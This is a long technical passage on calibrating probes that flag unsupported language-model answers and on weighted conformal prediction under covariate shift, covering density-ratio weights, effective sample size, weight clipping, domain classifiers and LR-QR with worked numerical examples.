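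Across all six models, 34.9% of responses contained unsupported material, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an F1 score of 0.763. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported responses that the probe flags). For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, only about 10% of responses contained unsupported material. The probe's AUROCs for these two models were still 0.811 and 0.824, but its F1 at the same threshold fell to about 0.40.

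Label shift alone would explain much of that drop. If precision and recall were both 0.763 in the pooled test, and the probe kept flagging the same shares of supported and unsupported responses, F1 would fall to about 0.52 at a 10% base rate. Changes in the scores themselves probably account for the rest. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that users must set a new threshold if their base rate differs from the one in the paper's dataset.

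This was a mild test in one respect, since the probe's training data included responses from all six models. Leaving one model out of training changed the AUROC for that model by about 0.02 at most. Other changes lowered AUROC more. Probes transferred to HaluEval with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Accidentally running the reading model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. In those cases the probe ranked responses less accurately, and a new threshold could recover only part of the loss.

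*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a similar failure in a probe that uses a model's activations to predict whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an external benchmark, the probe scored 3,093 of 3,913 cases above 0.9, although the model had seen enough in far fewer of them. The researchers conclude that the probe's ranking of cases transfers to the new benchmark but its operating point does not.

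They fitted the probe to a balanced pool, in which the model had seen enough about half the time. In seven of their test settings, the model had seen enough only 13% to 29% of the time. The AUROC in those settings was a modest 0.65 to 0.76, and the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible threshold. Using labels for just eight videos closed 93% of this gap.

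Even the best threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than a rule that always answers "not ready". Most of the improvement came from learning that the model had usually not seen enough. Split-conformal prediction needs at least nine labels for 90% coverage, so eight labels can improve a threshold but can't support a guarantee at that level.

### Which probe features survive a new dataset

A probe's input affects how well its ranking transfers. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 19 kinds of feature, using five language models and seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUROC of four features when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, from another dataset in the same format, or from a dataset in another format.

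| Feature | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last-token activation | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The first column averages all five models, and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B alone, so small differences between columns mean little. The mean activation is averaged over all answer tokens and all layers. The lookback ratio compares each attention head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the words the model has already written. Internal variance is only three numbers: how much the activations at different layers point in different directions, how widely they spread, and the entropy of the model's output probabilities.

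On familiar datasets, the mean activation did best. The lookback ratio still worked on new datasets in the same format but fell almost to chance in a new format. Internal variance scored lower on familiar datasets, but its performance barely changed on new datasets or in the new format. A probe with three inputs has little capacity to learn one dataset's peculiarities, which may be why it transfers better. Consistent with this, Srey and colleagues found that larger neural-network probes generally did worse than linear ones after a change of dataset.

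However, a developer should not simply adopt internal variance. When Srey and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma-3-12B, raw activations and attention features again lost much of their advantage, but the ranking of the individual features changed substantially. Some single-number features were also unstable, because two probes trained on different datasets could rank the same test answers in nearly opposite orders.

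The features that ranked answers best did not have the best-calibrated scores. On familiar datasets, the average gap between predicted probability and accuracy was 22.7 percentage points for the mean activation and 15.4 for internal variance. Srey and colleagues found that ranking and calibration could also diverge after a change of dataset. They did not set conformal thresholds, so their AUROCs indicate whether a threshold set on the new dataset could work, but not whether one set on the old dataset would.

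The ranking can get worse even when the subject and format stay the same. When Mishra and colleagues tested their medical probes on three unfamiliar styles of writing, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095.

### From short answers to long texts

Srey and colleagues also tested probes on individual claims from longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. A probe trained on the last-token activations of 256 claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.782 on other claims from the same set, but averaged 0.620 on eight other sets of texts. The entropy of the model's output probabilities, which requires no training, averaged 0.682 on those eight sets. Probes trained on the seven short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice datasets remained somewhat informative, but performed close to chance for several combinations of feature and subject.

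The proportion of correct claims also varied widely. For Qwen-3-8B, 33% of claims in the first set of biographies were correct, compared with 89% of claims about books. There would be a large label shift if a threshold were set on one and used on the other.

Some of that difference may come from how the claims were marked. Srey and colleagues had a language model check the claims in the first set of biographies against reference documents, but it judged the other claims without them. Kamath and colleagues found a related problem with a classifier whose training data included news questions. They examined 100 trivia answers that the classifier had confidently accepted but the answer key had marked wrong. In 62 cases, the model had given a valid alternative answer or selected a slightly different stretch of text from the one in the key. A researcher who relied on the key alone would count all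 100 as failures of the threshold.

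## What reweighting restores when the density ratio is known

In the two-group example, coverage fell by 12 points only because users asked more questions from group B than the calibration set contained. The calibration set had marked answers from both groups, but in the wrong proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which corrects the proportions by giving some calibration questions more weight than others when the developer computes the threshold. The method needs no marked answers from users, but the developer must know how much more or less common each kind of question is among users than in the calibration set.

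### Weights for the two groups

That number is the density ratio. For an input x it is

r(x) = p_test(x) / p_cal(x)

where p_test and p_cal are the densities of users' questions and calibration questions. Group A makes up 25% of users' questions and 75% of calibration questions, so its ratio is 1/3. Group B's ratio is 75/25, or 3.

If each calibration question counts r(x) times, averages over the calibration set match averages over users' questions. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) writes this as an identity that holds for any function f of an example:

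average of r · f over calibration questions = average of f over users' questions

Let f be 1 when the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. Of the 1,000 calibration questions, 750 come from group A and 250 from group B. At the old threshold of 4.48, the sets miss the true label on 30 questions from A and 70 from B. The missed questions have a total weight of 30 × 1/3 + 70 × 3 = 220, and all the questions have a total weight of 750 × 1/3 + 250 × 3 = 1,000. The weighted average of f is therefore 22%, which is the miss rate that users experience. The developer found it without marking any users' answers.

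The threshold therefore has to rise until the weighted miss rate is down to 10%. The exact rule also gives a weight to the new question. Each of the n + 1 questions gets the share

share of question i = r(xᵢ) / (r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ) + r(x_new))

and the threshold is the smallest value at which the calibration questions with nonconformity scores no higher than that value have a combined share of at least 1 − α. The new question's share counts as if its nonconformity score were infinite, because nobody knows its true label. When all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

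If W is the total weight of the calibration set, the rule allows the missed calibration questions a total weight of at most

αW − (1 − α) · r(x_new)

For a new question from group B, this limit is 100 − 2.7 = 97.3. For one from group A it is 99.7, so the threshold can differ slightly from question to question. Suppose that at a threshold of 7.39 (exp(2.0)), the sets miss 12 calibration questions from group A and 31 from group B. The missed questions have a total weight of 4 + 93 = 97, which is within both limits. An answer now needs a probe score of about 2.0 to be accepted, instead of 1.5. The Hungerford answer scored 2.2, so it is still accepted.

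Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that the exact guarantee would be lost if the new question's weight were left out. Leaving it out would be simpler, because every question would have the same threshold. But with ten equally weighted calibration questions and a 90% target, that threshold would be the ninth smallest score and coverage would be 9/11, or 82%. In large calibration sets the difference is negligible, provided that the weights are not too uneven.

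### The step of the proof that the weights repair

The ordinary proof uses exchangeability once, to show that each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the new one. This is false under covariate shift, but the correct probabilities are easy to find.

Imagine knowing the n + 1 examples z₁, …, zₙ₊₁ without knowing which is the new one. If it is example i, the other n came from the calibration distribution and example i came from the users' distribution. The density of that arrangement is

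p_cal(z₁) × … × p_cal(zₙ₊₁) × r(xᵢ)

because replacing p_cal(zᵢ) with p_test(zᵢ) multiplies the product by their ratio. The product of the p_cal terms is the same whichever example is new. The probability that example i is the new one is therefore proportional to r(xᵢ), which makes it exactly the share defined above.

In a collection of two examples from group A and one from group B, the group B example would be the new one with probability 1/3 under exchangeability. Here its weight is 3 out of a total of 3⅔, so the probability is 9/11, or 82%.

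The rest of the argument resembles the ordinary proof:

1. The set contains the true label exactly when the new example's nonconformity score is no higher than the threshold. Replacing the infinite placeholder with the new example's real score cannot change whether this is so. If the real score is above the threshold, its weight stays above the threshold and the threshold does not move.
2. Computed from all n + 1 real scores, the threshold depends on the collection of examples and not on their order. By definition, the examples at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight.
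3. **The new example is example i with probability equal to that example's share of the weight**, so it is one of the examples at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.
4. This holds for every collection of examples, so it also holds on average.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove the result for a wider class of data, which they call weighted exchangeable. Random variables belong to this class if their joint density has the form

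f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁)

where reordering its inputs does not change g. If every wᵢ is 1, the data are exchangeable. Covariate shift is the case in which every wᵢ is 1 except the last, which is the density ratio. For other choices the shares can involve sums over all orderings of the data, and these soon become too long to compute.

The weighted theorem gives a lower bound on coverage but, unlike the ordinary theorem, no useful upper bound. A single question can have a large share of the total weight, and coverage can then be well above the target.

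### What has to be true

The proof assumes independent examples, with the calibration questions all drawn from one distribution. It also needs three facts about the shift.

The covariate-shift assumption is that an answer to a given question is as likely to be right for users as it was in calibration. Without it, the ratio of the two densities would depend on the label as well as the input. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the general theorem allows this, but the developer still has to know the ratio. Under pure label shift, the ratio depends only on the label. If the model's accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, right answers get a weight of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, and wrong answers get 0.8/0.4, or 2. The developer would have to find out the new accuracy to compute these weights.

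The two distributions must also overlap, meaning that every kind of question users ask could have appeared in the calibration set. If users ask about a topic that could not have appeared there, its density ratio is infinite, and reweighting the other topics cannot make up for the missing data. A developer who can recognise such questions can have the system abstain on them.

Finally, the developer must know the ratio, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized to sum to one. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage is guaranteed with the true ratio but only approximate with a similar one. Prinster, Liu and Saria (*JAWS*, 2022) contrast these weights with the fixed ones that Barber and colleagues gave to older records. Fixed weights work for any kind of shift but usually leave some gap in the guaranteed coverage,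 which density-ratio weights avoid only under covariate shift.

Experiments where researchers create the shift themselves can meet all these conditions. Tibshirani and colleagues used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 random splits, they drew a shifted test set with probabilities from a formula they chose, so they knew the true ratio. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the unshifted test values and 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage of the shifted values to 90.8%. Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, built several shifts into a dataset for classifying dry beans by variety. With the true ratio, the weighted method's miss rate exceeded its target by at most 0.2 percentage points. Neither experiment involved a language model, but the theorem does not depend on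 where the scores come from.

### How many questions the weighted set is worth

Weighted coverage varies more from one calibration set to another, because a few heavy questions do much of the work. A common rule of thumb, the effective sample size, estimates how many equally weighted questions would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the two-group example, the squared weights add up to 750 × 1/9 + 250 × 9, or about 2,333. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,333, or about 429. With 1,000 unweighted questions, coverage would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. With 429, it would be about 1.4 points, slightly more than with the 500 questions in the earlier examples.

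Tibshirani and colleagues checked the rule on the wing data. They cut the calibration set to the effective sample size and ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted test data. Coverage varied by almost the same amount as it did for the weighted method on shifted data.

The rule can also be some way off, because it ignores whether the heavy questions are the ones near or above the threshold. Pournaderi derives the exact variance for large calibration sets. With n calibration questions, it is

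variance of coverage ≈ [α²K² + (1 − 2α)M] / n

where K² is the average squared weight in the calibration population, and M is the average, over all users' questions, of the weight if the set misses the true label and zero if it doesn't. In the two-group example most misses come from group B, whose questions have a weight of 3. That makes M about 0.28, and the standard deviation is 1.6 points instead of 1.4, so the 1,000 questions are worth about 350. Pournaderi compares three shifts with the same effective sample size, close to 44% of the calibration set. For 1,000 questions and a 90% target, his variances correspond to standard deviations of 1.6 points when the weight falls on high nonconformity scores, 1.1 when it falls on low ones and 1.4 when it is unrelated to them.

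*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a bound, rather than an approximation, on coverage for the one calibration set a developer has. In the two-group example, its inequality gives coverage of at least 85.2% for 95% of calibration sets, while the large-sample approximation gives about 87.4%.

The main example in the same paper shows that the largest weight alone is a poor measure of how much reweighting reduces the effective sample size. A subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of the test population, so its members have a weight of about 21. The average squared weight is only 1.2, so by the rule of thumb 1,000 weighted calibration questions are about as informative as 830 unweighted ones. A method that scales everything by the largest weight would instead treat the calibration set as 21 times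 smaller.

### Abstaining because a question is too unfamiliar

Suppose a topic accounts for 0.1% of the calibration population and 12% of users' questions, so each question on it has a weight of 120. If the calibration weights sum to 1,000, a new question on this topic has 120/1,120, or 10.7%, of the total weight. The calibration questions have the other 89.3%, so no finite threshold can reach 90%. The threshold becomes infinite, the prediction set contains both labels, and the system abstains whatever the probe's score.

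With W = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this happens for every weight above about 111. With equal weights, the same rule gives the usual minimum of nine calibration questions for a 90% target.

This behaviour is reasonable, since a calibration set of 1,000 questions contains on average one question about the topic. However, that one question can cause the system to abstain on many questions about familiar topics. If the old threshold misses its true label, its weight of 120 exceeds the limit of about 100 for ordinary questions too, so the threshold must rise to include it.

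The effective sample size does not always reveal this problem. It is about 66 when the calibration set contains one question on the topic. But about 37% of calibration sets will contain none, and for those it is misleadingly high, at nearly 1,000. A developer should therefore also check the weights of the users' questions.

### Weighting on the question, the activation or the score

So far x has been the group a question belongs to. Tibshirani and colleagues note that a simple variable like this is enough if it accounts for the whole shift, so that the inputs within each group have the same distribution in calibration and test. If the kinds of question users ask within group B also change between calibration and test, the weights of 1/3 and 3 are wrong. The developer then needs a more detailed x, which for a probe could be the text of the question, the full activation or the probe's score.

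In principle, the question and the activation are almost interchangeable. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token. They also looked for collisions in six models, using billions of comparisons, and found none. If each activation belongs to only one prompt, a model's chance of answering correctly given the activation equals its chance given the prompt. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the states differ by enough for a developer to estimate anything from them, and it doesn't cover models whose numbers have been rounded to low precision.

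The score is a different matter, since many unrelated questions share a score of 2.2. Weights based on the score are nonetheless sufficient under one condition: answers with a given score must be as likely to be right for users as in calibration. This follows from the weighted theorem in a few lines, although the published proofs do not treat probes specifically. Let s be the probe score and y the label. If P(y | s) is the same in both populations, then

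p_test(s, y) / p_cal(s, y) = [p_test(s) × P(y | s)] / [p_cal(s) × P(y | s)] = p_test(s) / p_cal(s)

The ratio depends only on the probe score s, so the pairs (s, y) satisfy the covariate-shift assumption with s as the input. The nonconformity score exp(−y · s) depends only on s and y, so the theorem applies and coverage is at least 1 − α. This holds even if the relation between activations and correctness has changed, provided the changes cancel out at each value of s.

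Meghrazi and Li prove a similar result for backward conformal prediction, a variant that fixes the size of the prediction set and estimates how often the set misses the true label. Their weights use the sorted nonconformity scores of all the candidate labels. The result requires that the true label's position in that order, given the scores, has the same distribution in both populations. Under covariate shift in the full input, they show that this holds if either the density ratio depends only on the scores or the scores capture everything in the input that bears on the true label's position. A linear probe with an AUROC of 0.76 probably doesn't meet the second condition.

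The condition fails in this invented version of the two-group example. The probe scores have the same distribution in both groups, with 40% of questions above 1.5 and none below −1.5. Of the answers that score above 1.5, 10% are wrong in group A and 70% in group B. The miss rates at the old threshold are then 4% and 28%, as before.

| | Weights on the score | Weights on an activation that identifies the group |
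|---|---|---|
| Weight in group A | 1 | 1/3 |
| Weight in group B | 1 | 3 |
| Effective sample size (of 1,000) | 1,000 | 429 |
| Estimated miss rate at the old threshold | 10% | 22% |
| Effect on the threshold | none | rises |
| Users' coverage afterwards | 78% | about 90% |

Because the scores have the same distribution in both groups, the density ratio of the score is 1 everywhere, and weighting by it has no effect. The effective sample size stays at its maximum, even though 55% of the accepted answers are wrong instead of 25%.

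Meghrazi and Li call this kind of error the reliability shift, which is the average difference between the set's miss rates on test and calibration inputs with the same scores. Here, the miss rate among questions that score above 1.5 is 55% for users and 25% in calibration. Those questions are 40% of the total, so the reliability shift is 0.4 × 30, or 12 points, which accounts for all of the lost coverage. The experiments on changes of domain suggest that such shifts are common. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, for instance, answers with the same model probability were much less accurate on unfamiliar datasets, and weights based on that probability could not have corrected for this.

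The activation is therefore the safer choice in theory, but weighting on it can require far more calibration questions. If activations had 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and users' questions shifted each one by 0.05 standard deviations, the average squared weight would be exp(4,096 × 0.05²), or about 28,000. By the rule of thumb, 28,000 calibration questions would then carry as much information as one question from users. If a probe used only one of the coordinates, its score would shift by 0.05 standard deviations, and with weights based on that score, 1,000 calibration questions would carry as much information as almost 1,000 questions from users. Real activations are not independent normal variables, but small differences can add up in the same way.

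Weights on the score never have a larger average square than weights on the activation, because each score weight is an average of the activation weights over questions with the same score, and averaging reduces the spread. For some shifts, only weights on the score work. In the earlier example of users who open with a greeting, the activations may not overlap at all, while the weights on the score are all 1.

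A small labelled sample of users' questions can expose a bad choice of weights. Pournaderi proposes comparing the unweighted distribution of nonconformity scores in that sample with the weighted distribution of the calibration scores. If the weights are right and the covariate-shift assumption holds, both estimate the same distribution. In the invented example, weights based on the probe score predict about 10 misses in 100 questions from users, but the developer would typically find about 22. A large difference means that the ratio is wrong or that the relation between inputs and labels has changed. A small difference does not prove that the assumption holds, because some changes don't affect the distribution of nonconformity scores.

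### Coverage by topic, acceptance and conditional shift

With the correct weights and the new threshold of 7.39, users' average coverage in the two-group example returns to about 90%. But coverage remains unequal, because the sets miss 1.6% of questions in group A and 12.4% in group B. Users who ask only about group B therefore get 87.6% coverage. The guarantee also applies to only one mix of questions. If group B's share later grew from 75% to 95%, the overall miss rate would rise to 11.9%, and the developer would have to compute new weights.

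Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage for every possible input would protect against every covariate shift, while weighting protects only against the shift the developer has specified. When there are only a few known groups, setting a separate threshold for each gives a stronger guarantee and doesn't require a density ratio. With 250 calibration questions, group B's coverage would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. Weighting becomes more attractive when there are too many groups for separate thresholds or when the inputs vary continuously.

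Weighting also does not make the probe any better at ranking users' answers. Raising the threshold on the probe score from 1.5 to 2.0 can only reduce the number of accepted answers, and a shift towards questions that the probe ranks badly may leave few answers above it. Tibshirani and colleagues saw a similar drawback on the wing data. Their weighted intervals were longer than ordinary intervals computed with the same effective sample size, because they had fitted the prediction model to unshifted data and did not adjust it.

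Weighting by the correct density ratio does not correct for conditional shift. In the earlier extension of the example, group B's miss rate at the old threshold rose from 28% to 40% because the model had become less reliable on the same questions. If misses at the new threshold rose in the same proportion, group B's miss rate there would rise from 12.4% to 17.7%. The overall rate would be about 14%, much better than the 31% without weights but still above the 10% target. The developer could not detect this from the calibration set, where the weighted miss rate would still be 9.7%.

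## Experiments with estimated weights

In the two-group example, the developer knew each group's share of both populations, so the weights of 1/3 and 3 were exact. In practice, developers rarely know the density ratio and must estimate it from the calibration set and a collection of user questions with ungraded answers. The weighted theorem gives no guarantee when the ratio is estimated, and in some experiments estimated weights have led to worse coverage than using no weights.

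### Turning a classifier's odds into weights

The usual method trains a second classifier, called a domain classifier. The developer labels every calibration question 0 and every user question 1, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. It learns nothing about which answers are correct. For an input x it estimates p̂(x), the probability that x came from a user, and Bayes' rule turns the odds into a weight. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, give the formula, which amounts to

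r̂(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x)) × n_cal / n_user

where n_cal and n_user are the numbers of calibration and user questions in the classifier's training data.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration questions, 750 from group A and 250 from group B, and 4,000 user questions, 1,000 from group A and 3,000 from group B. A perfect domain classifier gives a group A question a probability of 1,000/1,750, or 0.571, of being a user question. The odds are therefore 4/3, and multiplying them by 1,000/4,000 gives the correct weight of 1/3. For group B, the odds are 3,000/250, or 12, and the weight is 3.

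Without the correction for sample sizes, the weights would be 4/3 and 12, four times as large. The new question's weight would grow by the same factor, which cancels, so the exact weighted rule would give the same threshold. The correction matters when a method compares weights with a fixed limit.

Small errors in p̂ near 1 become large errors in the weight. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99, and 0.999 means odds of 999, so a question with the second probability counts about ten times as much. Laghuvarapu and colleagues warn that the method depends on well-calibrated probabilities and can produce extreme weights where users ask about things that are rare in the calibration set.

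### How much coverage a weight error can cost

Lei and Candès proved in 2021 that the expected loss of coverage is at most the average absolute error of the weights, a result that *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* states as

loss of coverage ≤ average of |r̂(X) − r(X)| over the calibration population

If the estimated weights are scaled to average 1, and the developer estimated them from data outside the calibration set, they are the exact weights for some other population of users. The weighted theorem then guarantees coverage of 1 − α for that population. Coverage for the real users can differ from coverage for that population by at most the total variation distance between the two populations, which is half the average error. The stated bound is therefore twice as large as necessary.

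Suppose the developer's estimate puts group A's share of users' questions at 37.5% instead of 25%. The weights are then 0.5 and 2.5 instead of 1/3 and 3, and the average error is

0.75 × 1/6 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.25

Under the bound, coverage could fall by up to 25 percentage points, or 12.5 with the sharper argument. The actual loss could be much smaller. For example, if the threshold misses the true label for 2% of group A and 14.8% of group B, the miss rate is 10% for the assumed mix and 11.6% for the actual mix, a loss of 1.6 points.

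The developer can't compute this bound, because it contains the true ratio. It is also hard to prove in advance that the error will be small, because a few rare questions with very large weights can dominate the average, and the developer has the least data on those questions.

### Why thousands of dimensions defeat the classifier

In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can split up to 4,097 points into any two groups, as long as the points have no special alignment. Logistic regression can therefore perfectly separate 500 calibration questions from 500 user questions, even if both sets came from the same source and the correct weight is 1 for every question. Larger coefficients then always improve the fit, so without a penalty on their size, p̂ approaches 0 for every calibration question and 1 for every user question.

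The calibration questions then have weights near zero, while a user's question has a huge weight that exceeds their total. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the system abstains on every question.

Developers often clip the weights to a fixed range, such as 0.1 to 10, as a precaution. All 500 calibration questions then have a weight of 0.1. If the new question keeps its weight of 10, it has 10/60, or 17%, of the total weight, and the system still always abstains at a 90% target. Some implementations leave the new question's weight out of the formula. The remaining weights are all equal, so the developer gets back the ordinary, uncorrected threshold. This failure would not show up in the effective sample size, which is at its maximum of 500 when the weights are equal.

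Training the domain classifier on separate questions prevents it from memorising the calibration set, but the estimated weights can still be very noisy. If the correct weight is always 1 and random error gives the log of the estimated weight a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, the average squared weight is about 55 times the square of the average weight. By the rule of thumb, 1,000 calibration questions would carry as much information as 18.

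Reducing the number of dimensions first can help. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that reducing embeddings to 32 dimensions raised measured coverage under one kind of shift by 33 percentage points for one safety classifier and 20.5 for another. However, the shifted prompts also contained a different mix of harmful and harmless labels.

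Reweighting can also do harm when the shift is small, as in this example adapted from *Weight Clipping*. Suppose 99% of users' questions come from the same population as the calibration set, and the other 1% concern a topic that makes up one in a million calibration questions. The total variation distance is about 0.01, so a developer who ignored the shift would lose at most about one percentage point of coverage. But the correct weight for the topic is about 10,000. If the estimator's data include 40 user questions on the topic and no calibration questions on it, nothing keeps the estimated weight from being even higher. Any calibration question that resembles the topic can then determine the threshold almost by itself.

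### Putting a limit on the weights

*Weight Clipping* builds the limit into the estimation instead of clipping afterwards. It starts from a standard method, least-squares importance fitting, which chooses the weight function w that minimises

½ × (average of w² over calibration questions) − (average of w over users' questions)

This equals half the mean squared error of w plus a constant, so minimising it brings w close to the true ratio without needing to know that ratio. The new method considers only functions capped at a limit B, which makes the estimate less sensitive to a few unusual questions.

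Capping removes some of the weight that users' questions should have. The true weights average 1, so the missing amount Δ is 1 minus the average of the capped weights. The developer can estimate Δ without labels. In the worst case, the prediction set misses the true label on every question responsible for the missing weight. To allow for this, the developer can replace α with (α − Δ)/(1 − Δ).

In the rare-topic example, a cap of 2 makes Δ about 1%, so the developer only has to raise the coverage target from 90% to 90.9%. In the two-group example, the same cap removes 25% of the weight, which is more than α, so no target would be high enough. Capping therefore suits shifts in which a few questions have extreme weights, but not large changes in the overall mix of questions.

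The theorem in *Weight Clipping* covers the estimated weights. The number of questions it requires depends on the cap and on how complicated the weight functions can be, but not on how large the true weights are. In experiments on synthetic data and iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, coverage was more stable with clipped weights than with ordinary estimated weights. The experiments did not involve language models.

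Laghuvarapu and colleagues also cap the weights, at 30, and require them to average about 1. Their method, kernel mean matching, searches directly for one weight per calibration example instead of fitting a weight function. It looks for weights that make weighted averages over the calibration set match averages over the test inputs for a large family of smooth functions at once. The largest remaining mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

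A selective version of the method drops test inputs that the calibration set represents badly and repeats the matching on the rest. The coverage claim then applies only to the inputs it keeps, which were about half in the experiments.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested estimated weights on molecules. A neural network predicted properties such as toxicity, and its last hidden layer supplied 64 numbers for each molecule. The test set was the 15% of molecules least like the average. The table gives the average gap between target and actual coverage, in percentage points, over targets from 50% to 90%. The domain classifier was a logistic regression on the same 64 numbers.

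| Dataset | No weights | Domain classifier | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV data, the domain classifier's weights left coverage further from the target than using no weights, even with only 64 dimensions. Kernel mean matching did better than the domain classifier on four of the five datasets. The selective version did best throughout, but its task was easier because it excluded the molecules least like the calibration set. On BBB-Martins, a dataset on whether molecules cross from the blood into the brain, its coverage was still 21 points from the target.

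Their theorem covers the weights that the method actually computes. It assumes that the chance of a low nonconformity score changes smoothly with the input, and it bounds the gap between actual and target coverage by

C × MMD + 2ε + (5 + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √(effective sample size)

where C and ε measure how smooth the relation is, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 and the effective sample size of 429 from the two-group example, the last term alone is 30 percentage points. Getting that term down to 5 points would take an effective sample size of about 15,500. The theorem shows that coverage approaches the target as the data grow, but it certifies little at the sizes a developer is likely to have.

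### Fitting a threshold without estimating the ratio

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating weights altogether. Their method, LR-QR, fits a threshold h(x) on the nonconformity score that can differ from one question to the next. It minimises

(pinball loss of h on labelled calibration questions) + λ × [average of (βh)² over calibration inputs − 2 × average of βh over users' inputs]

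Quantile regression uses the pinball loss to estimate a percentile. The developer chooses λ, and the method fits β together with h.

The first term would be enough with unlimited data and a suitable family of functions. The argument goes as follows:

1. At the minimum, a small change to h in any permitted direction g cannot reduce the pinball loss.
2. This means that, over the calibration population, the average of g(x) × (1 − α) equals the average of g(x) counted only where the prediction set contains the true label.
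3. If the density ratio r is one of the permitted directions, set g = r. The first average is then 1 − α, and the second is users' coverage.

So the fitted threshold would give users the right coverage without anyone estimating r. With limited data, however, a family of functions large enough to contain r is likely to overfit. The second term counteracts this by pulling βh towards r. The squared distance between βh and r expands into the two averages in the formula, which can be computed without labels, plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice of h.

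Joshi and colleagues first tested the method on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, each described by 127 numbers. They created four distribution shifts by calibrating on communities where a given racial group was less common and testing on the others. Coverage with ordinary conformal prediction was too low in two cases and too high in the other two, while coverage with LR-QR stayed closer to the target.

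Their second experiment is more like the problem with probes, because the inputs came from a network's hidden layer. An image classifier had to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments a laboratory had applied to cells. Lighting and cell shape varied between laboratory experiments, and Joshi and colleagues held out each of 14 experiments in turn as the test set. With a 90% target, these were the average absolute deviations from it:

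| Method | Deviation from 90% coverage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary split-conformal prediction | 5.36 |
| Weighted, with a domain classifier on the hidden layer | 4.03 |
| Doubly robust method, which also estimates the ratio | 2.62 |
| LR-QR | 1.56 |

The domain classifier's weights removed only about a quarter of the deviation. LR-QR removed about 70%, and its prediction sets were similar in size to those of the other methods. The published version of the paper, *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025), adds a language-model experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects.

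The theorem applies to the fitted threshold but allows two kinds of error. One shrinks as the data grow. The other is (1 − α) times the average distance between the true ratio and the closest function in the family. If that distance were 0.2, the theorem would allow coverage to fall 18 points below a 90% target. In the crime and cell experiments, the family consisted of linear functions of the inputs or of the hidden layer. A linear function may approximate a ratio badly. For example, when two normal distributions differ only in their means, the ratio grows exponentially.

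### Weights from sentence embeddings

Another way to avoid the problem of having too many dimensions is to estimate the weights from a simpler description of each question and use the activations only in the probe. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a sentence embedding, a list of 384 numbers that a small separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. They train a domain classifier on the embeddings and convert its odds into weights in the usual way.

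Lin and colleagues also replace the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. Every question in a batch then gets the same threshold, and an unfamiliar question can no longer make its own threshold infinite. In the earlier example, the calibration weights summed to 1,000 and a question with a weight of 120 forced the system to abstain. If the largest calibration weight were 3, the threshold would stay finite and the system could accept the answer. The change makes prediction sets more informative but removes a safeguard against topics that the calibration set barely covers.

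The rule can still make the system abstain on everything if the calibration weights are very uneven. At a 90% target, this always happens when the effective sample size is below 9 and never happens when it is 81 or more.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 16 open language models and 17 MMLU subjects. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects, they calibrated on one subject and tested on the other, with a target coverage of 90%. The nonconformity score was one minus the model's probability for an answer option. Without weights, every model's coverage fell well short of the target on some pairs, and several models' coverage fell short on more than half. Weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and reduced the number of pairs below the target, while modestly increasing the size of the prediction sets.

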